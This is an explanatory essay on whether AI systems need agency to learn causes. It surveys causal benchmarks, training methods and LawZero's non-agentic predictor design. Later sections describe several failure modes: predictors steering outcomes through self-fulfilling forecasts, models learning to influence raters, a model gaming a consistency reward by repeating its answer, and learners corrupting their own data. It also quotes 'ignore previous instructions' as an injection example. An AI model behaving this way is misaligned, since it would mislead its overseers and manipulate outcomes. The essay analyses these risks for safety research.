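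Suppose three neighbours each either take an umbrella to work or leave it at home. Anna decides by tossing a coin, Ben copies Anna on nine days out of ten, and Carl copies Ben on nine days out of ten. In a second case, Carl tosses the coin, Ben copies Carl and Anna copies Ben, again on nine days out of ten. The example is adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues, who use abstract variables.

| | Anna decides first | Carl decides first |
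|---|---|---|
| All three do the same | 81% of days | 81% of days |
| Only Anna differs | 9% | 9% |
| Only Carl differs | 9% | 9% |
| Only Ben differs | 1% | 1% |
| Carl takes an umbrella if someone makes Anna take one | 82% | 50% |

Making Anna take an umbrella for a couple of weeks would probably show who is copying whom, which a century of records would not, even with a faster computer to analyze them.

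Observations can also hide an effect completely. In another of the chapter's examples, half the patients take a treatment, and half recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The records would look like this if the treatment were useless, but also if a quarter of all patients needed it to recover and none of them happened to take it. In the second case, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

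Once the answers about observations are known, specifying the answers about interventions can still take much more information. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), it can take on the order of n² extra bits, even for simple models with n yes-or-no variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at the same rate, and 24 variables make 276 pairs. The n² figure is a worst case, and many real systems will have a simpler structure.

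### The argument that a learner must act

LawZero wants a system that models causes, but it plans to train that system on conditional probabilities, which are associations. The critic of its programme mentioned earlier concludes from results like these that no quantity of associations will turn into causal knowledge. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the programme, blames reinforcement learning for much of the danger from AI. The critic replies that reinforcement learning also lets a system discover new causal models, because the system tries things and sees what happens. The critic also argues that a laboratory that forbids its AI to explore will always be behind laboratories that allow it.

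A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the critic had conceded most of the argument by accepting causal assumptions as an alternative to acting, since useful assumptions are easy to find. The commenter's examples were that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The reply was that time order won't solve much, and that a system relying on what people have written would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

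In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) argue more broadly that agency is a source of intelligence, not just an extra ability that a system gains once it is intelligent. An agent acts on expectations that may turn out to be wrong, so every action also tests its model of the world. In their words, "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." They think intelligence and agency evolved together for this reason. Even a sponge larva, which swims toward light and looks for a place to anchor itself, has to solve problems by acting, and animals with more developed agency came to solve a wider range of problems.

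Chai and Railton's main AI example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. The example shows how much a system can learn from its own actions, but AlphaZero acted only inside games whose rules its developers had already programmed, and its moves had no effect on the outside world. Medicine and politics have no comparable set of rules to program. Chai and Railton acknowledge that simulators capture only part of the real world and that skills learned in simulation often transfer badly. A system confined to a simulator can learn what follows from the causal rules its developers programmed, but it can't discover that those rules are wrong.

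Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, also start from agency. They regard any model that distinguishes actions from observations as causal, and they think organisms form such models in order to act. They add that much research on causal learning has made its problem needlessly hard by starting from passive observations, when an agent can often intervene and look. A child who wants to know which switch works the lamp will flip the switches. But this argument supports only the claim that acting makes learning easier. Their list of the ways people learn causes also includes the order of events, demonstrations by others and explanations in language, none of which requires the learner to act.

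### Is the idea of a cause an agent's idea?

Some philosophers think that action is tied to the concept of causation itself, not only to how we learn about causes. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended the agency theory of causation, which holds that our ordinary notions of cause and effect depend essentially on our ability to intervene in the world. The title compares causation to colour. Just as we can't explain "red" without mentioning how things look to creatures with eyes like ours, on this theory we can't explain "cause" without mentioning what it is like to bring one thing about by doing another. If so, a system that had never done anything might use causal words correctly without quite having the concept of a cause.

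One objection to the theory is that people talk about causes nobody could manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that causes earthquakes. A defender can answer that we learn the idea of causation from things we can move and extend it to things that resemble them. But the more our causal talk depends on such extensions, the less we can infer from the theory about what a competent speaker must be able to do.

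James Woodward objects that an intervention needs no agent. He does define causation in terms of interventions, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises his account as the view that causal claims are claims about what happens under interventions. But he defines an intervention by its place in the causal structure. It has to change one variable in a way that affects the outcome only through that variable. A person can do this deliberately, but a natural event such as a landslide can also do it. Bareinboim and colleagues follow him in describing interventions as changes from outside the system, and add that in many settings this means an outside agent acting deliberately.

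Michael Dummett's thought experiment of intelligent trees, which observe the world but can never act on it, illustrates the disagreement. According to a strict agency theory, the trees could learn which events follow which but would lack our idea of a cause. On Woodward's account, they could acquire it. Suppose a landslide blocks a stream, and a pond further down dries up. A tree that had watched the valley for centuries could work out that the stream feeds the pond, if it could rule out other explanations, such as a drought that both loosened the soil and dried the pond. But it would have to wait for landslides to happen, because it couldn't cause another one to check its conclusion.

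Price has replied to Woodward that the two accounts are closer than Woodward believes. He accepts that the agency theory lacks some elements that Woodward rightly stresses, but maintains that causation is still subjective in the sense he and Menzies intended, once that sense is stated properly. Even if he is right, the consequences for machines are limited. A blind person can learn a great deal about colours from people who see them, including which colours will clash in a room. If causation resembles colour, a system that has never acted might similarly learn from the writings of agents to answer causal questions well, and that ability is the causal understanding that matters for safety.

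### Assumptions in place of experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem covers every possible causal model that fits the observations, but researchers rarely consider them all. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that they get around the barrier by considering only models that satisfy certain assumptions, which they sometimes justify by expert knowledge. The question is how much researchers can learn about causes from observations and reasonable assumptions.

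Time order shows which way any umbrella copying runs. If Anna leaves home at seven, Ben at eight and Carl at nine, Carl can't be the one who decides first. But time order doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. The three neighbours might all be reading the same weather forecast at six, and then making Anna take an umbrella would have no effect on Carl. Severity is a common cause of this kind in the drug records discussed earlier. Time order therefore rules out arrows that point backwards, but it doesn't show that any of the remaining arrows are real.

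Under other assumptions, some patterns of correlation can be informative about causes. Suppose that flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated across a large number of cars, but each is associated with a car that won't start. If failing to start drained both the battery and the tank, flat batteries and empty tanks would tend to occur together. They don't, so the arrows must run from the battery and the tank to the failure. This reasoning assumes no hidden common causes, and that the variables are not independent merely because several effects cancel out. Bareinboim and colleagues call such assumptions arguably mild, and say they often allow researchers to recover fragments of the causal graph. But the case of the patients whose treatment appeared useless would violate them.

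The assumptions also don't settle which of many graphs is correct. Whether Anna or Carl decides first, their choices are correlated, and the correlation disappears once we know what Ben did. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no method that uses only independences can tell them apart. Choosing between them requires a stronger assumption or an experiment.

So the commenter on LessWrong was right that assumptions are accessible, but the person who replied was also right that general ones support only limited causal conclusions. Learning causes without acting depends mostly on specific assumptions, such as that the severity of a disease affects who receives a drug. People know many facts of this kind, many of them from past experiments.

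### Learning from other people's experiments

A reader of a medical journal can learn from the results of interventions without treating anybody. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, use this point against the view that systems trained on text can't get beyond associations. They say the training is passive but the data aren't necessarily observational, because text can include the results of experiments.

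The main experiment took place in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E. Each episode used a new causal graph with new strengths for its arrows. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and recorded what happened to the others. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the intervention that would achieve it. A neural network learned to copy the expert's actions from a large collection of these episodes. During training, the network never chose an action and saw the result.

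To test whether the network had learned more than its training graphs, Lampinen and colleagues left out of training every graph in which D affected E, directly or indirectly. They then let it act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. The network experimented on each variable, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more often than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value of E or intervening on the variable most correlated with E.

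A second version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked those five for the network. It learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen. The variety of the training data made a large difference. The main experiment used 1,277 different graph structures. With 428, the network still handled some new graphs, but less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

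Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that was trained only to predict the next word of a text and is far behind current models. In their game, the player earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, but didn't know which of the three counted. The player could find out by changing one object and seeing whether picking it earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples in which only two of the three properties counted, and then played a game in which the third one did. It succeeded when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but not when they showed only the moves and the rewards. Internet text often contains such explanations, for instance in scientific articles and accounts of how someone fixed a bug.

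These results don't show that acting is unnecessary. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase, or let the network only watch the variables vary naturally, it did much worse, though watching was better than nothing. The network had learned how to discover causes from other people's experiments, so someone still had to intervene on each new graph. The worlds also had only a handful of variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust results in general.

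By copying an expert that pursued goals, the network learned to pursue goals itself, with some skill, in new worlds. This is the more awkward problem for anyone who wants understanding without agency. Lampinen and colleagues say that transferring goal-directed behaviour to new causal structures is a key aspect of agency. The experiment therefore separates causal learning from acting during training, but not causal understanding from agency. To separate those too, a system would have to learn from the outcomes of experiments without also learning to choose as the experimenters did. This is one aim of LawZero's training method.

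### Asking about interventions instead of making them

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) appears to show that a language model needs an agent built around it before it can discover causes. The paper uses a test called Corr2Cause. Each problem lists which variables in an imaginary system are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim, such as that A and B have a common effect. The model has to say whether the claim holds in every causal graph that fits the list. The original test has 7,524 problems with two to six variables.

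Roy and Parbhoo argue that the usual ways of training or prompting a language model must fail on large problems. In a large problem, a right answer and a wrong one can differ by only a few words in a very long text. They prove that the gap between the model's scores for the two answers is at most

$B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}$

where B limits the size of the model's weights, κ limits the size of the features it uses to represent texts, and δ measures how different the two answers look in terms of those features. By their estimate, δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables. Going from 6 variables to 24 would therefore divide δ by 16 and the largest possible gap by 4.

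The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to lazy training, which changes a network so little that its features stay practically the same. The paper leaves open whether a network that learns new features would avoid the problem.

In their alternative, an ordinary program directs the language model, which receives no further training. The model first proposes eight candidate graphs, and the program gives each a probability of one in eight. The program then picks the yes-or-no question that should narrow down the candidates most. Every question has the form "Does this variable change if someone sets that one?" The model answers three times, and the program uses the majority answer to update the probabilities, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong. If four of the eight graphs predict "yes" and the model answers "yes", those four rise from 12.5% to 22.5% each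 and the other four fall to 2.5% each. The program repeats the questioning and updating for up to 20 rounds.

The program greatly improved scores on the original test. Roy and Parbhoo report F1 scores, which combine the share of true claims a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. GLM-5.1, the strongest model they used, scored 34.2 out of 100 when asked directly and 93.2 with the program around it. The much weaker LLaMA-7B went from 26.8 to 72.6. Conventional training of LLaMA-7B on about 200,000 similar problems had given a score of 92.0, about the same as GLM-5.1 with the program.

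The paper also includes a harder test of 18,000 problems with 7 to 24 variables. A smaller language model trained on 1.3 million such problems was right 70% of the time on the smallest graphs and 35% on the largest. GLM-5.1 with the loop fell from 91% to 80%. But the correct answer to every problem in this test is "no", so a program that always said "no" would get full marks. The scores may reflect how readily each system rejects a claim more than how well it understands large graphs. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its method's average advantage over conventional training, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

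Nobody in this study intervened on anything. The program asks the language model what would happen under an intervention, and the model answers from the same list of correlations. Roy and Parbhoo argue that these answers are as good as a physical experiment if the model is right more than half the time, and their argument depends heavily on that assumption. They illustrate their method with a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C, and a fork, in which B affects both A and C. These two graphs are Markov equivalent, although the paper states that they are not. A real experimenter could tell them apart by changing A and seeing whether C responded, but a model that has only the correlations can't, because the correlations are the same in both cases.

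The variables in these problems are meaningless letters, so the model can't be drawing on knowledge of real experiments either. The improvement most likely comes from the loop breaking one difficult piece of reasoning into many easy ones and keeping track of the results. This suggests that language models often fail to draw causal conclusions that their evidence already supports, but it isn't evidence that a system gains causal information by becoming an agent.

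### Who has to do the experiment?

Learning causes requires either strong assumptions or interventional data, which comes from cases where something outside the system being studied set the cause. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't require the learner to have set the cause itself. A program that reads the results of a drug trial can draw the same conclusions from them as the doctor who ran it.

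A system that intervenes does have an advantage, because it knows how the action was chosen. The earlier hospital records also describe actions, but severity influenced who got the drug. A system that copies or reads about other people's actions can easily mistake this sort of record for an experiment. If it assigned the drug itself by tossing a coin, it would know that severity had played no part. But a system can also read in a trial report that the researchers assigned patients at random. It then has to trust the report, as human scientists do for nearly everything they know outside their own laboratories.

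Lampinen and colleagues' experiment comes close to separating the two roles. Their expert followed a fixed routine, setting each variable once, in order, from a random starting point. A simple script could run that routine in a new world and pass the results to a network that never chose anything. The researchers didn't try this, but the network would receive the same kind of information as one that ran the experiments itself.

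A fixed routine works with five variables, but with thousands, someone has to decide which experiments are worth doing, which makes the Michigan argument stronger. Existing records cover the questions people have already thought to ask, so a system that depends on them will know little about a new disease. It could recommend experiments for people to carry out, but then it would be affecting the world through them. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that give the wearer instructions for a task and adjust them according to what happens. They count this system as an agent, although the human does all the physical work.

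How much agency this involves depends on how the system chooses its recommendations. In Roy and Parbhoo's design, a short program, rather than the language model, picks the next question by calculating how much the answer should narrow down a list of graphs, and anyone can read the calculation. The program still favors some outputs over others, but only for how much they should narrow the list. If the questions were real experiments, a person could also refuse any that seemed dangerous. This would slow the system down, as LawZero's critic says, because it could learn about a new drug only as fast as people were willing to approve and run the trials.

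## Do models that answer causal questions well also act well?

Researchers can check whether causal understanding and skill at acting go together by testing the same language model for both. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models correctly answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions, most of them about commonsense or invented situations. Zečević and colleagues argued the same year that such models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts they have memorised.

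### Causal questions in 2026

Scores now depend heavily on the kind of question. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about the effects of 40 real policies that economists and other social scientists had already measured. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and two Claude models scored between 67.6% and 79.8%. Some of the hardest cases had surprising results. For example, when daycare centres began to fine parents who came late, more parents came late, because the fine turned a moral obligation into a purchase. The models got this case right in only 39% of trials, although the original study is very widely cited. Across all 40 cases, accuracy had no clear relation to a study's citation count, which the paper takes as evidence against the parrot view. This evidence is weak, because the paper used only studies prominent enough to be in the training data.

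Models do worse on open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 of these questions to six models in *The Illusion of What If*. The questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each causal step was present in the text and whether the answer covered the important mechanisms. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.33. The ranking may be biased because the judge and the winner come from the same developer.

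Even with a complete description of the causes, a model can get the answer wrong. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 short programs that specified every causal rule in a system of up to ten variables with meaningless names. When asked about interventions and counterfactuals, the model got all the required values right in 44.73% of cases. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) adds that tests of reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals are still scarce, and that high scores on the simple ones don't show that a model can handle long or complicated cases.

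*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests a further skill, choosing experiments. Models had to recover a causal graph from observations and a limited number of interventions. For finding the right arrows, a classical algorithm scored 42.7 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, while randomly drawn graphs scored 23.6. Deb and colleagues therefore present the results as a check on their benchmark, which they plan to recalibrate. Both models have since had successors.

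### Answering questions and repairing faults in ACED

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares answering and acting most directly. Each task gives the agent a written scenario based on a hidden causal model. The agent reads the variables' names and descriptions, and can ask for observations or set variables and see what happens. The benchmark's code contains the whole causal model, so it can calculate the result of any experiment and the true value of any answer.

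ACED-Query is a suite of tasks with fixed questions about systems of 10 to 30 variables. In one task, the agent must find a change to a medical screening programme that detects disorders earlier without producing more false positives. Expanding the panel of tests works because it raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives about the same. The core of the suite has 60 decisions like this one and ten tasks that involve listing all the causes or effects of a variable. The agent has four turns, so it can request data three times before answering.

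In the other suite, ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has fallen, and the agent must find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. Some controls act on the cause, some only relieve symptoms, some do harm and the rest do nothing. The agent has 32 turns and 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and can write code to analyse the results. The variables have realistic names, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on what it already knows about such systems.

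In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day, but the best setting is 25.6. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. An agent that trusted these correlations would adjust the wrong thing.

Chen and colleagues score a recommended fix â by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

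$B(\hat a) = \max\left(0,\ \dfrac{U(\hat a) - U(\varnothing)}{U(a^*) - U(\varnothing)}\right)$

Here U is the expected value of the system's true objective, ∅ means doing nothing and a* is the best fix a computer search could find. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, correcting the irrigation raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre, so a passing fix must reach about 1,005. The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the misleading correlates, and saying whether raising each effective control helps or harms. The explanation passes if it earns at least 80% of the available credit. A repair is accepted only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

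Seventeen models answered the set questions, and twelve of them attempted repairs in 54 worlds. Each model answered the questions under three designs. In one it only reasoned about summaries of the data, in another it could also write code, and a third, "modular" design split the work into separate stages.

| Model | Core questions right, range over three designs | Core questions right when writing code | Repairs accepted |
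|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83–94% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79–90% | 79% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64–81% | 81% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73–79% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47–77% | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41–77% | 77% | 43% |

Gemini ranks near the top on the causal questions but completed only one acceptable repair in 54 attempts. Astra has the best repair results, although it ranks near the bottom on the questions under two of the three designs.

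### Is the difference between the suites real?

Astra's low scores on the questions probably have more to do with the format than with its understanding. Under the modular design it got 41% right, slightly less than the 45% it got by guessing without data on a larger set of similar tasks. Neither Astra nor Sol made any correct decisions under that design when the task included a safety constraint, although Astra got half of those decisions right when it wrote code in a single prompt. The software also couldn't interpret about 6% of requests from Claude models and 21% of requests from the others, and each of these used up one of the four turns.

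The code-writing scores allow a fairer comparison, because agents can also write code in the repair suite. On that measure, Gemini beats Astra by one question out of 70, so the data don't show that models which answer well act badly, or the reverse. Models with almost identical scores on set questions can differ widely in how well they investigate a fault. Gemini, Gemma, Sol and Astra score within two percentage points of one another on the questions, but their repair rates range from 2% to 43%.

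Some of that difference may come from memory. During a repair, the agent sees only its latest result and whatever notes it wrote on the previous turn. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full conversation instead, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. Sol didn't improve. Gemini was not among the five models in this experiment, so poor note-taking could still explain part of its failure. Unlike the questions, repairs also involve hidden causes and exact doses.

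Agents run experiments in both suites, but the question in ACED-Query specifies which effect to look for, while in ACED-Repair the agent has to decide that for itself. The difference is closer to that between analysing a trial and knowing which trial to run, so the two suites don't separate pure knowledge from pure action.

Being good at investigating is also different from having goals. The prompt specifies every agent's goal and how the benchmark will grade the result. Astra's 43% therefore measures its ability to investigate and gives no information about its propensities.

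### Where repairs go wrong

The software can grade any experiment as if it were the final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
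| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Gemini was more likely than Opus to find a control that mattered, but it then rarely found the right dose or the second control it needed. This could be a failure of causal reasoning, statistics or search, and the benchmark doesn't separate these. Agents that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it.

Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. So an agent can make a change that works while misunderstanding why it works. This matters for safety because overseers might hope to judge an agent's abilities by how well it explains its actions.

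Agents almost never repaired faults with two independent causes. Opus repaired about one in 60 of these worlds, Astra one in 18 attempts and Sol none. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes, and if each cause accounts for half of the loss, an agent that removes only one scores 0.5 and fails. Having to set two controls doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because Astra fixed 61% of the worlds in which two controls work mainly in combination. Models did equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. These worlds also contain a second cause, which Opus failed to address in the three worlds where it wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups.

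A short script with no language model did almost as well as the best agent. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose of the best one or two. With the same 15 experiments it fixed 51% of the worlds, against an average of 53% for Astra, although it kept all its data in memory, which the agents couldn't do. The script has no causal graph and can't explain a fault well, so a system can carry out many useful interventions with very little causal understanding. This doesn't contradict the theorems that link competence to causal models, because they concern agents that cope with every change, and the script never fixes a fault with two independent causes.

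### Training models to reason about causes

Comparing existing models can't show whether causal understanding improves action, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test is to train a single model to reason better about causes and see what else changes. Several groups now know how to train models this way.

Astorga and colleagues have a language model write a causal system as a computer program, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the true answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, so they can generate practically unlimited training questions. The model being trained attempts these questions, and the researchers train it only on its correct solutions before moving on to larger systems. The variables have meaningless names so that the model can't use remembered facts.

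This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, from 14.73% to 39.18% on new systems of the same kind. Its score on medical systems, which it hadn't seen in training, rose from 18.26% to 31.07%. It also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language and on problems written by other researchers. A slightly larger model improved about as much when trained on systems it had written itself as when trained on systems written by GPT-5. But every question comes with the full causal rules, so the model learns to work out consequences and gets no practice in discovering causes, which the repair agents have to do.

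*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports a larger apparent gain. After reinforcement learning on 3,500 causal questions, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of numerical causal reasoning rose from 27.2% to 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. About a third of the gain came from a short initial stage of training on worked examples. The model kept most of its advantage when the researchers reworded the questions.

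Some of this gain may come from learning how the answer key works. In the paper's sample problem, an outcome called "appearance" is high 43.58% of the time when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% of the time when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases where congestion was low, high congestion would have made high appearance more likely. The natural answer is no, but the key's answer is yes, because it is computed by subtracting the second figure from the first and counting any positive result as a yes. A model trained on such problems can learn this convention, but o3 had no chance to, and it did worst on questions of this type.

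*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's answers without an answer key. Its method, double counterfactual consistency, has the model answer a question, change something in it and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. Suppose a shop sells three boxes of six eggs, which makes 18 eggs. The model might change this to four boxes and get 24, then go back to three. If its third answer isn't 18, it has made a mistake somewhere.

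The simplest use of the check needs no training. The model tries again until its first and third answers agree, which took about four attempts on average. Lin and colleagues also used agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning. Both versions generally improved results on school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant detail, although worked examples in the prompt hurt some Qwen models. Results on altered programming problems were mixed, and there was little or no gain on the original mathematics problems. A model can also earn the reward by repeating its first answer, and one model began to do this when the researchers trained it for longer than usual.

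How well the training transfers depends on the method. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on counterfactual questions about code also improved answers to word problems, but training on worked solutions did not. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning, but only for some model sizes and levels of question, and mainly in models that already reasoned fairly well. Developers also use reinforcement learning to give models goals, which makes it harder to study understanding separately from agency.

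### The missing experiment

These studies measure whether causal training improves causal reasoning or mathematics. A short search found no study that measured a model's skill as an agent, or its harmful behaviour, before and after such training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) instead trained models only on agent tasks and then tested them on difficult science questions. Imitation training lowered the score from about 51.5% to 44.6%, while a method based on reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 53.4%. The training method can therefore affect a model's general abilities even when the kind of task is the same, so any test of causal training has to control for the method.

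A direct experiment would train some copies of a model on causal simulators and others, in the same way and for the same time, on mathematics with no causal content. The remaining copies would get no extra training. The researchers would first check that the causal group had improved on unfamiliar causal questions, then test every copy on new repair worlds, ordinary agent tasks and opportunities to do harm, such as the dangerous tools in PropensityBench. They should instruct the model to carry out some of the harmful tasks and let it choose whether to carry out the others.

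If the causal group became better at repairs than the mathematics group, this would support the view that causal understanding makes agency easier to obtain. If it succeeded at harmful tasks more often, but only when told to attempt them, understanding would have made the model a more effective tool without changing its propensities. It would be more worrying if the model behaved harmfully more often without being asked, since this would suggest that causal training changes propensities too.

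The experiment would need a fairly capable model and many test worlds. Most causal training so far has used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter model in ACED completed no acceptable repairs, so a small improvement at that size might not show up. Qwen3.8-27B, whose acceptance rate was 19% when it could see its full history, would leave room for the score to rise or fall. At an acceptance rate of about 20%, the standard error is roughly 5 percentage points with 54 worlds and 2 points with the full set of 540. Each type of training would also need several runs, because even without retraining, Sol's acceptance rate on the same 54 worlds varied between 22% and 43%.

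## Can a system be trained to predict consequences without preferring any of them?

LawZero is trying to build a system, Scientist AI, that models cause and effect without preferring any outcome. Its central component is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a predictor can model agents, their deceptions and the effects of its own answers without choosing those answers to bring about particular effects.

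They trace the unwanted goals of current language models to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text written by people who want things, and it may pick up their drives. In the second, developers reward answers that people rate highly, which teaches the model to influence the raters. LawZero plans to change both the training text and the measure of success.

### Separating facts from claims

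The change to the text, called contextualization, uses software to rewrite the training data so that each claim comes with its source. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy made it. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements keep plain factual wording. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Whether the source was right becomes a hidden variable whose probability the predictor has to estimate.

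Suppose one bank in ten is insolvent, and a newspaper reports insolvency for 80% of insolvent banks and 20% of sound ones. After one such report, the probability that a bank is insolvent is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A report from a second, independent newspaper with the same record would raise it to 64%. But if ten websites copy the first newspaper's report, the probability should stay at 31%. To get this right, a predictor has to model what caused each report. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, but a predictor trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who make it.

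Contextualization should also make a model less likely to imitate agents. A model trained to continue text learns to write threats and pleas where a person would write them, whereas a predictor given "this person wrote a threat" has to explain why the person wrote it. Bengio and colleagues expect the same format to give some protection against instructions hidden in documents, because the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something someone wrote.

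Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. The predictor could also learn what people say about a subject without learning what plain factual statements about it mean, because outside mathematics and the formal sciences most of its data would be claims. To address this, they propose a second network, the Explainer, which suggests possible explanations for each record. Whenever a source claims something, the Explainer has to include the possibility that the claim is true, so the predictor gets practice at judging facts in every field. They then assume that facts will usually provide the simplest explanation of what many different sources say, though they note that this needs testing. The assumption seems safer for the melting point of a metal than for a subject on which most sources share the same mistake.

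### Which training signals are forbidden?

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior, which gives some probability to every causal model that a computer program can express and favours shorter programs. Each model's probability then rises or falls according to how well it explains the data. If $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ the dataset, the ideal answer to a question about y in context x is

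$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$

Once the prior and the data are fixed, the ideal answer to every question is a single probability, which a preference about outcomes cannot change. No computer could calculate these probabilities exactly, so the network has to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it reports its best estimate of the probability and nothing else influences its answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

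A system might adopt accurate prediction as a goal and seek power to achieve it, for example by making the world simpler so that its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor trains on a fixed set of records. Nothing it causes later can improve its score on them, so training gives it no reason to seek power.

The reply holds only if developers keep information about later effects out of training. This is the requirement of consequence invariance, and it forbids developers to:

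- reward an answer for its effects on the world, including the approval of the person who reads it;
- choose between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out after release;
- feed the results of the predictor's own published answers back into the same training run;
- let error signals pass back through a published forecast, which would teach the network which forecasts have convenient effects;
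- reward the network for its expected future performance, as training methods that plan ahead do.

Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences. They may also record what happened after it published a forecast and include those records in later training data, treated like any other observation. But they must not let the results of deployment influence which future predictor they select. This rule would be hard for a company to follow, because its customers will want the forecaster with the best track record.

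Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. A predictor has this property if it gives the same answers after the possible futures are relabelled in a way that changes neither the past nor any prior probability. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, provided that this is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. This predictor is not consequence-invariant, because swapping left and right changes its answers. If it were, its forecast of a 75% chance of a step to the right at +5 would require a forecast of a 75% chance of a step to the left at −5, but it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to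 the right at both positions.

A predictor that always pushes the marker back toward zero still satisfies the formal property, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a trained network will make errors that break the symmetry. They therefore require only that training treat mirror-image predictors alike. If the starting networks are also symmetrical, training is no more likely to produce a predictor that steers to +10 than one that steers to −10, but it could produce either by accident.

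### Evidence that the training loop matters

Some small experiments show why the rules have to cover the selection of versions as well as the reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their scores either by predicting well or by making their own data easier to predict. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first, the second stops varying on the next step. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error on the first number but makes the second perfectly predictable.

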